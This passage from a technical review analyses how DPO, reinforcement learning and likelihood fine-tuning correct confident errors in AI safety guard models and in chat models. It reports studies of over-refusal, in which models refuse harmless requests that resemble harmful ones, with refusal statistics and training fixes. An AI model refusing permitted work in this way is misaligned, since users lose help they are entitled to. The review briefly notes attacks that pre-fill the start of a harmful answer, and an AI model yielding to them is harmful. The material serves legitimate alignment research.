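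After deployment, they changed how they built the pairs. Each day they look for videos on which KuaiMod's verdict conflicts with user feedback, such as a video it passed that many users reported. People decide the correct label, and the larger model writes an analysis that leads to it. This analysis becomes the chosen answer, and the deployed model's wrong output becomes the rejected one. This method suits confident errors much better because it does not need a correct output from KuaiMod, so it can include an error that KuaiMod would repeat in a thousand samples.

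A few hundred examples are enough for a daily update. In live tests where KuaiMod's verdicts decided which videos to stop promoting, user reports fell by 24% on one Kuaishou service and 19% on another. These tests measured the effect of using KuaiMod at all, so they can't show how many errors the daily DPO rounds corrected.

### What a first round of DPO left behind

*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard, based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, to judge a question, any image with it, and another model's reasoning and answer. Three larger models analysed and labelled each training example. Examples on which all three agreed went to likelihood fine-tuning, and those on which they split two to one went to DPO, with a majority model's output as the chosen answer and the minority model's output as the rejected one. A second round of DPO started from errors that remained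 after the first.

The guard had written neither answer in these first pairs. If its own mistake differed from the minority model's, DPO was lowering the probability of text the guard was unlikely to produce anyway.

After two epochs of DPO, Xiang and colleagues ran the guard on its 4,950 training examples. Where the guard disagreed with the label, another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decided which was right. It judged the label correct in 726 cases, so the guard still misclassified at least about 15% of its training examples. The paper doesn't report how many the guard misclassified before DPO, so the share that DPO corrected is unknown. The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO can leave many of its own training pairs ranked in the wrong order.

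For the second round, they kept the chosen answers for these 726 examples but replaced the rejected answers with the guard's own wrong outputs. They also added 287 examples that the three labelling models had each labelled differently, and experts picked the right and wrong answers for these. Average F1 across the four test sets, weighted by their size, was 90.7 after fine-tuning, 92.1 after the first DPO round and 93.1 after the second.

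The second round had about 63 updates, compared with about 310 in the first, and a lower learning rate. A gain of one point from so little training suggests that the guard's own mistakes make useful rejected answers. But the experts' examples may have produced part of the gain, and repeating the 726 right answers might also have helped.

The stages also differed in ways unrelated to the loss. Fine-tuning updated all the model's weights, while DPO updated only a small set of added ones. Safe examples made up 42% of the fine-tuning data and half of the first DPO round's data. This difference may have changed how readily the guard flagged borderline cases.

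In work on confident errors, Qwen3-VL-Plus is useful as a referee because it keeps the guard from training against its own correct judgments when the original label is wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus agreed with the experts on 96% of 150 test items, although it is probably less accurate on disputed cases.

### Reinforcement learning in place of pairs

AdaGuard (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checks an AI agent's actions against rules that the user supplies. It writes an analysis and then lists any violated rules. The model was fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning without preference pairs, using a variant of GRPO with eight sampled outputs for each input.

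If all eight outputs get the same reward, none is above average and the example has no effect on training. Feng and colleagues give partial credit for a partly correct list of rules, which makes identical rewards less common. But the model gets no credit when it lists violations for a permitted action or lists none for a forbidden one. Either mistake gets a reward of −0.5, apart from a small penalty for very long outputs. When the model makes either mistake confidently, all eight outputs will therefore usually get the same reward, and training won't correct it.

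If the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains at least one right answer only 0.8% of the time. When it does, training strongly reinforces that answer, which has a normalised score of about 2.6. The method can therefore correct such an error in principle, but it would take about 125 groups on average to produce the first right answer.

The results after this stage were mixed. The table gives the change in the share of correct verdicts on the researchers' own test and on DynaBench, an outside one:

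| Model size | Own test, 1,000 cases | DynaBench, 543 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 81.7% to 82.6% | 51.0% to 51.4% |
| 4B | 89.9% to 89.3% | 72.6% to 71.8% |
| 8B | 88.4% to 89.5% | 74.8% to 76.8% |

For the largest model, each gain is 11 more correct verdicts and comes from a single training run. Feng and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because they evaluated the fine-tuned models earlier and prepared the inputs somewhat differently. A second training stage can also hurt chat models. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) found that DPO after fine-tuning moved different models in opposite directions.

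### Who writes the chosen answer

The source of the right answer largely determines whether a confident error can be used in preference training. The table compares these sources and shows whether the developers also tried likelihood fine-tuning on the same errors.

| Guard | Errors in the pairs | Who wrote the chosen answer | Likelihood fine-tuning on the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Guard | Wrong in one or two of three attempts | The guard | No, only on examples wrong in all three |
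| AIMS, label-error DPO | Descriptions of intent that led to a wrong verdict | Students | Beforehand, on the same answers, but not continued as a comparison |
| GuardReasoner | Examples with both right and wrong outputs | The guard or a related model | Mixed into the DPO stage, with no separate run |
| KuaiMod before deployment | Examples with both right and wrong outputs, and faulty training analyses | The guard, or a larger model with reviewers' corrections | Beforehand, on the same dataset, but not continued as a comparison |
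| KuaiMod after deployment | Wrong verdicts on new videos | A larger model, given a human label | No |
| GuardTrace-VL, first round | Examples on which three other models split two to one | One of those models | No |
| GuardTrace-VL, second round | Examples still wrong after DPO, and three-way splits | One of those models, with experts choosing for the three-way splits | No |
| AdaGuard | No pairs, but examples with unequal rewards | The guard, by sampling | No |

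When a guard has to write its own chosen answer, the procedure tends to exclude examples the guard gets confidently wrong. Allowing more attempts recovers these examples only slowly, and most of the examples the procedure keeps are ones the guard was already close to getting right.

An answer from a person or a larger model avoids this, but its wording may be so unlike the guard's own that the reference margin starts far below zero, which weakens DPO. Developers can reduce the difference in wording by showing the guard the correct label, having it write a rationale, and then removing the label from the prompt before training. They should check these rationales, since a model that has been shown the label may justify it badly.

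A classifier that outputs only a verdict needs none of this, because its two labels already form a pair for every confident error.

The missing comparison would also take little compute, since GuardTrace-VL's second round used only 1,013 pairs and about 63 updates. Fine-tuning a copy of the same checkpoint on the 1,013 chosen answers, at a few learning rates, would show how much of the final one-point gain in F1 required the rejected answers. Recording the verdict margins on the 726 remaining errors before and after both runs would show which loss flipped the most confident errors.

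## Cases where preference training failed or made confidence worse

DPO stages have mostly raised guard models' scores slightly. But several research groups have reported that preference training changed nothing, made the right answer less probable, or made a model more confident in its mistakes. The training loss often fell as intended in these runs, so the failures could not be detected from the loss alone.

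### Three failed attempts on a Portuguese chat model

A Brazilian national laboratory trained Manacá, a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters, from scratch on Brazilian Portuguese. After instruction tuning, it complied with almost every harmful request. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes three attempts to change this with DPO, two on the model's first generation and one on its second.

One first-generation attempt used pairs from a public dataset, none of them written by Manacá. It brought no improvement. The other paired refusals with harmful answers, both generated by the model itself, and used $\beta=0.1$. The developers ran it twice:

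| Learning rate and epochs | Steps | Reward margin | Training accuracy | Refusals of held-out harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$, 2 epochs | 24 | 0.006 | 56% | No effect |
| $10^{-6}$, 3 epochs | 153 | 1.03 | About 100% | 0 of 16 |

A reward margin has no maximum, so the longer run's margin of 1.03 can't be "perfect", as the developers describe it. The margin is $\beta$ times the improvement in log-odds over the reference model, so 1.03 means an improvement of 10.3 nats. The log-probability of the refusals rose by 8.5 nats and that of the harmful answers fell by 1.8. DPO software usually counts a pair as accurate if the log-odds of the preferred answer have improved on the reference at all. If a harmful answer started 40 nats ahead of the refusal, it would still be about 30 nats ahead after this training, and the pair would count as accurate. At a reward margin of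 1.03, DPO's weight on a pair is 0.26, more than half its starting value of 0.5, so the loss still provided a substantial gradient.

The developers add that DPO's training metrics compare two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.1% and training raises its log-odds by 4 nats, the model would open with a refusal about 5% of the time when sampling, and never when it always picks the most probable token. Gains on later tokens would not change these rates.

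The second-generation attempt used about 28,400 pairs from an outside dataset, plus a second public dataset. It also failed, which is evidence against the developers' suggestion that DPO had too few examples to overcome the model's strong tendency to comply. The developers don't report the number of steps, $\beta$ or the margins for this attempt.

Likelihood fine-tuning then succeeded from the same second-generation checkpoint. The final version trained on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to benign requests and 1,700 general examples. It refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from roughly 1 to 3%. An earlier version with only 10.6% general data refused half of 34 harmless test requests. More general data and more helpful answers reduced this to 11.8%, and the rate was 9.2% on a larger set of 184 harmless requests.

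This case contradicts the usual claim, since cross-entropy changed a strongly held behaviour that DPO had not changed. It doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the data differed and the learning rates may have too. It also involves a single small model, and 0 refusals in 16 prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. But the 10.3-nat improvement shows that DPO can look finished when it has made only part of the needed change.

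### When the chosen answer loses probability

In Manacá's longer run, the refusals at least became more probable. But DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen answer, as long as it lowers the rejected answer's probability more. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this likelihood displacement.

A small example shows how it happens. A model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and training should make it prefer "No" to "Never". The model computes each logit by multiplying a hidden value by a fixed number for the word, then adding a constant. The numbers are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to raise the hidden value, because −1 is greater than −2. But each unit of increase also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1:

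| Increase in hidden value | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Odds of No against Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 22 to 1 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 59 to 1 |

The DPO loss falls at every step, but the model eventually gives the opposite answer. This can happen only if words share features. If training could adjust each logit separately, a DPO step would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen answer would always gain probability.

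Real models behave in much the same way. The researchers behind *Unintentional Unalignment* first fine-tuned three models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt and a pair of one-word answers. These are some of the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen and rejected answers | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
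|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The bottom row is the closest to a safety verdict because its two answers are opposites. The probability moved to versions of the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, which have the same meaning. A guard could also shift from "safe" to "Safe", and software that expects the exact label might then fail to read the verdict. A score calculated only from the two label logits would not show this change, so a developer should also record the two labels' total probability.

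In all of these runs, the model already favoured the chosen answer before DPO. When the model is confidently wrong, the right verdict starts with a probability near 0.1%, which leaves little room for it to fall. Displacement would instead shift probability from the wrong verdict to some third output. As long as the two labels keep nearly all the probability, increasing the right verdict's margin over the wrong one must make the right verdict more probable.

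### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same researchers found that displacement had more serious effects in whole responses. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every harmful request in SORRY-Bench. The researchers marked a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or both were harmful answers.

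After preference training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Training shifted probability away from both refusals and toward compliance.

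To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states. Let $H^{+}$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H^{-}$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

where CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. A high score means that an update against the rejected response also pulls down the chosen one. On UltraFeedback, subsets of 512 pairs with higher scores lost more log-probability on their chosen responses, in exactly the order that the scores predicted. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the losses.

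Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Training on another dataset, in which people had labelled responses from various models, caused no displacement either.

For a guard that writes rationales, displacement is mainly a risk when both outputs in a pair reach the same verdict. The intent-faithfulness pairs in the AIMS study had matching verdicts, and average F1 fell slightly after training on them. The study doesn't report the probability of the chosen outputs, so displacement may not be the cause. Pairs built from confident errors have opposite verdicts, so they should be less prone to displacement, although a long shared rationale could still make the two outputs similar.

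### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

The squeezing effect is a related problem, which Ren and Sutherland identified and Ren explains in more detail. When training lowers the probability of an answer, the probability it loses has to go elsewhere, and most of it goes to whichever other answer the model already favours. For a downward step of size $\eta$ on answer $r$, the logits change by

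$$\Delta z_r=-\eta\,(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other answer } i$$

The model's top answer has the largest $p_i$, so its logit rises most. Suppose a model gives 98% to its top answer, 1.9% to the right one and 0.1% to the answer that training pushes down. After one step with $\eta=1$, the top answer has 99.2% and the right answer only 0.7%. The step lowered the probability of the answer it was pushing down by less than 0.1 percentage points, but it cut the right answer's probability by more than half.

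Later work links the effect to rejected answers that were improbable from the start. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds that the effect occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration on the favourite in reinforcement learning, where training penalises poorly rewarded samples. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple classifier without a language model and proposes detecting very improbable rejected answers and shrinking the updates on them as a remedy.

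A confident error is the opposite case, because the rejected verdict is the model's most probable answer. According to Ren's result, the probability it loses goes mainly to the next most probable answer, which is the right verdict when there are only two labels. The squeezing effect therefore gives no reason to expect DPO to fail on a confidently wrong "unsafe".

DPO also pairs each downward push with an upward one. When both act on the same context, as they do for a one-token verdict, the $p_i$ terms cancel and only the chosen and rejected logits change. Ren notes that the effect still persists in practice and that explaining it requires looking at how updates interact over many steps. In longer outputs, the chosen and rejected texts stop sharing a context once they diverge, so each later token of the rejected text is pushed down without an upward push in the same context.

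When a guard that writes rationales is trained against rejected rationales from another model, it may already assign that text very low probability. Pushing the probability down further could strengthen the guard's own faulty rationale. GuardTrace-VL's first DPO round carried this risk, and its second round reduced it by using the guard's own wrong outputs as the rejected rationales.

### Training the two answers separately

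Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace two weaknesses in safety training to DPO's gradient. First, the gradient that raises the safe response's probability fades once that response's logit has risen somewhat more than the harmful one's, even if the safe response is still improbable. How quickly it fades depends on $\beta$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it fades only over tens of nats. Second, the loss doesn't stop responses outside the pair from gaining probability that the safe response loses, which is how displacement occurs.

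Their method, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), replaces the pairwise comparison with two separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi(y^{s}\mid x\oplus y^{h}_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{h}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{h}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^{s}$ is a refusal and $y^{h}$ a harmful answer. The first term is likelihood fine-tuning on the refusal when it follows the opening words of a harmful answer. This trains the model to stop partway, which matters because some attackers write the start of the harmful answer themselves. The second term, called negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. A variant gives more weight to tokens important for refusing, such as "Sorry".

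Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with DOOR and compared it with likelihood fine-tuning, DPO and DOOR's second term alone. They report that DOOR greatly increased resistance to several kinds of attack, including those that supply the start of an answer. DPO only weakly trains a model toward the safe response, and they addressed this by bringing back cross-entropy.

On a two-way verdict, DOOR's gradient can be worked out directly. If $p$ is the probability of the right verdict, the likelihood term pushes the margin with a force of $1-p$, and the other term starts with a force of $p$. The table follows one verdict from a margin of −6.9 to +6.9, with $\beta=0.1$ for DPO and DOOR:

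| Loss | Push at 99.9% wrong | Push at 50% | Push at 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| DOOR | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

DOOR keeps nearly its full push until the error flips, so it would correct an isolated confident error quickly. But it also starts with a push of 1 on verdicts that are already right, so, like DPO, it gives a minority of errors no extra weight in a mixed dataset. At 99.9% confidence in the right verdict, DOOR still has two thirds of its push and DPO has 40%, while cross-entropy has almost none. This lasting push helps flip errors, but it also keeps raising confidence afterwards.

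### Confident factual errors after preference training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this continued push makes chat models confidently wrong about facts. They tested models on 22,267 trivia questions and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. Five base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each. Their chat versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

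Prompt format accounts for a large part of this increase. When the researchers gave the chat models plain question-and-answer prompts instead of their usual chat format, about half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. The researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but these counts could support that only for Mistral. Even with plain prompts, the three chat models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models.

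The researchers also tracked Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Likelihood fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
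| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

In Tülu 3, likelihood fine-tuning quadrupled confident errors, and DPO then more than doubled them again. The data changed along with the loss at each stage, so the table can't isolate the effect of either loss. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, likelihood fine-tuning removed most confident errors. The results probably differ because Qwen3-4B was trained on the tasks in the test, while Tülu 3 was trained on general instructions.

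When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question at a moderately high temperature, Mistral's confident errors persisted in 68% of cases, and only 7% of the samples contained the right answer. As with guards, sampling on such errors would therefore yield few correct answers to use as the chosen responses in preference pairs.

Their theoretical explanation is that DPO's gradient on the margin is never zero, so the loss can always fall further, however large the margin. That is also true of cross-entropy on an unambiguous label, so the two losses differ in how quickly the gradient shrinks. The proof also covers only the margin between the two answers in a training pair. It doesn't establish that the model will become more confident in a wrong answer to another question. That depends on how updates to the shared weights affect that answer, which has to be measured.

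### A ceiling on the margin

To limit this growth, Huang and colleagues add a ceiling to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\min\big(\beta\,[m-m_{\text{ref}}],\,M_{\max}\big)\Big),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first-token prediction, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, its gradient is zero. The ceiling is lower where the reference model was unsure, so training can't add as much confidence there.

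Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on 3,000 chat preference pairs, with and without the ceiling. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors and answered 47.8% of questions correctly.

| Epochs | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy | With ceiling: confident errors | With ceiling: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
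| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth epoch, far beyond the usual length of DPO training. After one epoch, ordinary DPO had added only 15 confident errors, and the ceiling reduced the total by 2.4%. On three other starting checkpoints, the one-epoch reduction was between 5% and 11%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from protecting a model from overtraining, which stopping earlier would also do. Even with the ceiling, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for ordinary DPO.

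In short training, a larger $\beta$ worked about as well as adding the ceiling. After one epoch at $\beta=0.2$, ordinary DPO produced 1,595 confident errors and the version with the ceiling produced 1,593. At $\beta=0.05$, where DPO's training signal weakens more slowly, the counts were 1,701 and 1,599. Making the ceiling depend on entropy added little. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO made 153 confident errors, DPO with a fixed ceiling made 142, and DPO with an entropy-dependent ceiling made 138.

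The constants would need to change for a safety classifier. With $M_0=3.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, the verdict margin can improve by up to 38 nats before training stops. A model that started out 99.9% confident in the wrong verdict would end up far more confident in the right one than is useful. Lowering $M_0$ to 0.91 would stop training on that example at 90% confidence in the right verdict, but an example that starts at a margin of −13 nats would stop at −3.9, still wrong. IPO has the same weakness. The SLiC hinge avoids it by limiting the verdict margin itself rather than the improvement.

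### How repairs create new confident errors

A loss that can move one verdict by many nats can also move similar verdicts by many nats. Suppose a guard labels the harmless prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" unsafe with 99.9% probability, and correctly labels a similarly worded harmful prompt unsafe with 95% probability. Suppose also that the harmful prompt is not in the training set, and that each nat of improvement on the harmless prompt lowers the harmful prompt's margin by 0.3 nats.

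If training stops when the guard is 90% sure that the harmless prompt is safe, that verdict has moved by 9.1 nats. The harmful prompt's margin drops from 2.9 to 0.2, so the guard still labels it correctly, but barely. If training continues until the harmless verdict has moved by 30 nats, the harmful prompt's margin falls to −6.1. The guard then labels it safe with 99.8% confidence, a new error that lets a harmful request through.

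Cross-entropy can do the same damage, but its gradient on the repaired verdict's logit has fallen to 0.1 by the time that verdict reaches 90% probability, which limits the damage under plain gradient descent. Adam weakens this protection when a batch contains only repaired errors. Under either optimiser, DPO at $\beta=0.1$ keeps widening the log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected verdicts for tens of nats.

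Including similar harmful prompts in the training set and limiting the verdict margin can both reduce this spillover. To check whether it fell, a developer needs to count how many held-out verdicts changed from right to wrong, and how many of those the guard now gives with more than 90% confidence.

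## Correcting a model that refuses harmless requests

Chat models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, a mistake much like a classifier's false alarm. Researchers call this over-refusal and have tried to correct it with both likelihood fine-tuning and DPO. Likelihood fine-tuning has made models much more likely to answer, including on prompts outside the training data. DPO has given erratic results, partly because many of its training pairs did not discourage refusing harmless requests.

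### What makes a refusal entrenched

The first few tokens of a response largely determine whether it is a refusal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues compared a base Llama model with its chat version on harmful requests, token by token, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later on. Some of this difference comes from training unrelated to safety, but Bach and colleagues expect likelihood fine-tuning and DPO to produce the same concentration on early tokens, because both losses sum token log-probabilities.

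The opening of a response therefore works like a decision about whether to refuse. If $q$ is the total probability that the model opens with a refusal, the log-odds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ measure how strongly it leans toward refusing. At $q=0.999$ they are 6.9 nats, the same as for a classifier that is 99.9% sure of the wrong label.

A refusal differs from a verdict in what has to replace it. The right alternative to "unsafe" is one other token, while the right alternative to a refusal is a long helpful answer, and countless answers would do. Researchers usually pick one answer and one refusal and compare them with the refusal margin:

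$$r(x)=\log p(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x)-\log p(y_{\text{help}}\mid x)$$

The refusal margin $r$ has the opposite sign to the verdict margin, so a positive value favours the mistake. For whole responses, $r$ also depends heavily on length. Suppose a refusal has 15 tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 0.3 nats, and an answer has 200 tokens, each with 0.5. The refusal margin is then 95.5 nats, even if the model answers every time, because each particular answer is very improbable. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect but gives the opening tokens no more weight than later ones.

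A refusal is entrenched when its opening log-odds are high on the original prompt and on paraphrases of it. Refusal counts can't show which refusals are entrenched, because most studies have the model always choose its most probable token. A model with $q=0.6$ is much closer to answering than one with $q=0.999$, but both may then refuse every time.

Long answers also make entrenched refusals harder to correct with DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, most of DPO's gradient on a pair is gone once the pair has improved by 29 nats. If that improvement were spread evenly over the 215 tokens in the example, the choice of opening would gain less than 0.3 nats of the 6.9 it needs. In practice the opening gains more than an equal share, but Manacá's failed DPO runs fit this pattern. Cross-entropy also spreads its gradient over a long answer, but its gradient on the first token stays close to 1 until that token becomes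 probable.

### How far likelihood fine-tuning moves the margin

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured refusal margins before and after training. They fine-tuned three chat models for five epochs on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers, and 100 harmless look-alikes with answers. A variant removed some directions from the look-alikes' gradients, as explained below. The table gives the average refusal margin on look-alikes held out of training:

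| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.187 | −0.086 | −0.141 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.215 | −0.093 | −0.118 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.159 | −0.081 | −0.113 |

The paper's formula uses whole responses, but the values are so small that they are probably averages per token. If so, Gemma gave a typical token of the refusal 1.21 times the probability of a typical token of the helpful answer before training, and 0.92 times afterwards.

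Ordinary likelihood fine-tuning changed the sign of the average margin in all three models. It also produced 83% to 92% of the total movement, and the projection added the rest. These results contradict the idea that likelihood fine-tuning leaves refusals unchanged. However, they are averages, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many individual margins crossed zero or how far the most entrenched refusals moved.

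The models' behaviour changed less evenly. This table gives the share of 1,269 held-out prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult look-alikes, that each model answered:

| Model | Before training | SFT | Contrastive stage, then SFT | SFT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 70.0% |

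Llama 2 7B refused 73.5% of these prompts before training and 34.0% after likelihood fine-tuning, so the training corrected at least 54% of its refusals. For the 13B model, it corrected at least 49%. Many of the corrected refusals may have been hesitant, but the changes are large for a training set with only 100 look-alikes.

Gemma answered fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts after likelihood fine-tuning, and five runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. But it improved from 69.8% to 80.9% on XSTest. Apparently, an average margin over whole responses can improve while the model still starts with a refusal. Gemma was also trained at a seventh of the Llama models' learning rate, so it may have needed more updates.

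Newer models need less correction. Qwen3-8B answered 84.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before training and 86.0% after likelihood fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' full method, which combines the projection with a contrastive loss, reached 86.1%.

### Directions that refusals and answers share

The projection tests whether overlap with harmful prompts holds back corrections. For a look-alike, let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient of the loss with a refusal as the target, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient with the helpful answer as the target. Let $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ be the average gradient from harmful prompts with refusals. A small step of size $\eta$ on the harmful prompts changes the look-alike's refusal margin by about

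$$\Delta r\approx\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}},\;\bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle$$

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts strengthens its preference for refusing a harmless look-alike over answering it whenever the gradient from the harmful prompts is more similar to the gradient for refusing the look-alike than to the gradient for answering it helpfully.

Gradients from harmful prompts also resemble each other, so they add up. In Llama 2 7B, ten directions accounted for 78% of their total squared length. The figure was 57% when the same refusals were attached to ordinary prompts, and 29% when those prompts were paired with helpful answers. Much of the concentration therefore comes from the refusals, which repeat the same few phrases.

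Chen and colleagues checked a condition under which the harmful gradient must raise the refusal margin, and found that the condition held for 70% to 84% of held-out look-alikes. But when they took an actual step, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.24 to 0.37. The formula identifies a real influence but predicts its size poorly for individual prompts.

Their remedy removes the ten directions from each look-alike's helpful gradient and leaves the harmful gradients unchanged. This discards part of the training signal for the helpful answer, but it can help when a step toward the answer within those directions would raise the refusal's log-probability more than the answer's. That was the case for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes. Both responses are polite replies to the same prompt, so training on one can make the other more probable. *ORPO* reports the same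 effect for chosen and rejected responses.

This can't happen with a two-label verdict, because raising the probability of the right label always lowers the probability of the wrong one. Applying the projection to a classifier that outputs only a verdict would discard useful gradient without any benefit.

One control casts doubt on how much the projection itself contributes. Removing ten random directions from the gradient lowered Llama 2 7B's share of answered prompts from 66.0% to 59.7% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 89.8% to 84.9% on XSTest. With more than a million trained weights, ten random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control should have matched ordinary fine-tuning. The unexplained six-point drop on OR-Bench-Hard is as large as the projection's gain on that benchmark.

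Directly reducing the weight of harmful prompts in the loss mostly made the model more willing to answer all requests, including harmful ones. When Chen and colleagues halved that weight, Llama 2 7B answered 68.6% of OR-Bench-Hard, up from 66.0%, but its safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 86%.

### Separating the prompts first

A model can stop refusing harmless prompts that look harmful, without becoming less safe, only if it can tell them from harmful ones. To test whether it can, Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama 2 7B's internal activations. In the middle of the network, at layer 13 of 32, a classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless look-alike 86% of the time, compared with 68% near the output, at layer 29. Training the middle layers was also more effective. With the full method, the model answered 77.0%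 of OR-Bench-Hard prompts after training the middle layers, compared with 56.0% after training the last ten.

Lu and colleagues add a contrastive stage before safety training to strengthen this distinction. It uses 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts, without responses. At one intermediate layer, the loss pulls together the activations of prompts from the same group and pushes the two groups apart, while all later layers stay frozen. The loss has little effect on pairs that the model already separates well.

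Lu and colleagues connect activations to training influence with an upper bound. Under several assumptions, the influence $\mathcal{K}$ between prompts $x$ and $x'$ satisfies

$$\lVert\mathcal{K}(x',x)\rVert\le c\,h_{x'}^{\top}Q\,h_x+\Delta$$

where $h$ is a prompt's activation at the chosen layer, $Q$ weights its components, $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is a small error. Making the activations less similar lowers this ceiling. It doesn't guarantee that the influence itself falls, since the influence may have been well below the ceiling to begin with, so the measured gains are stronger evidence than the proof.

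Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they retested the method. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on OR-Bench-Hard by 3 to 7 points in all three models. On XSTest, however, adding the contrastive stage reduced the share of prompts answered from 80.9% to 72.0% for Gemma and from 89.8% to 84.4% for Llama 2 13B. Lu and colleagues had started from base models, while the retest used chat models that already refused many look-alikes. Separating the groups may work better before a model has learned to refuse.

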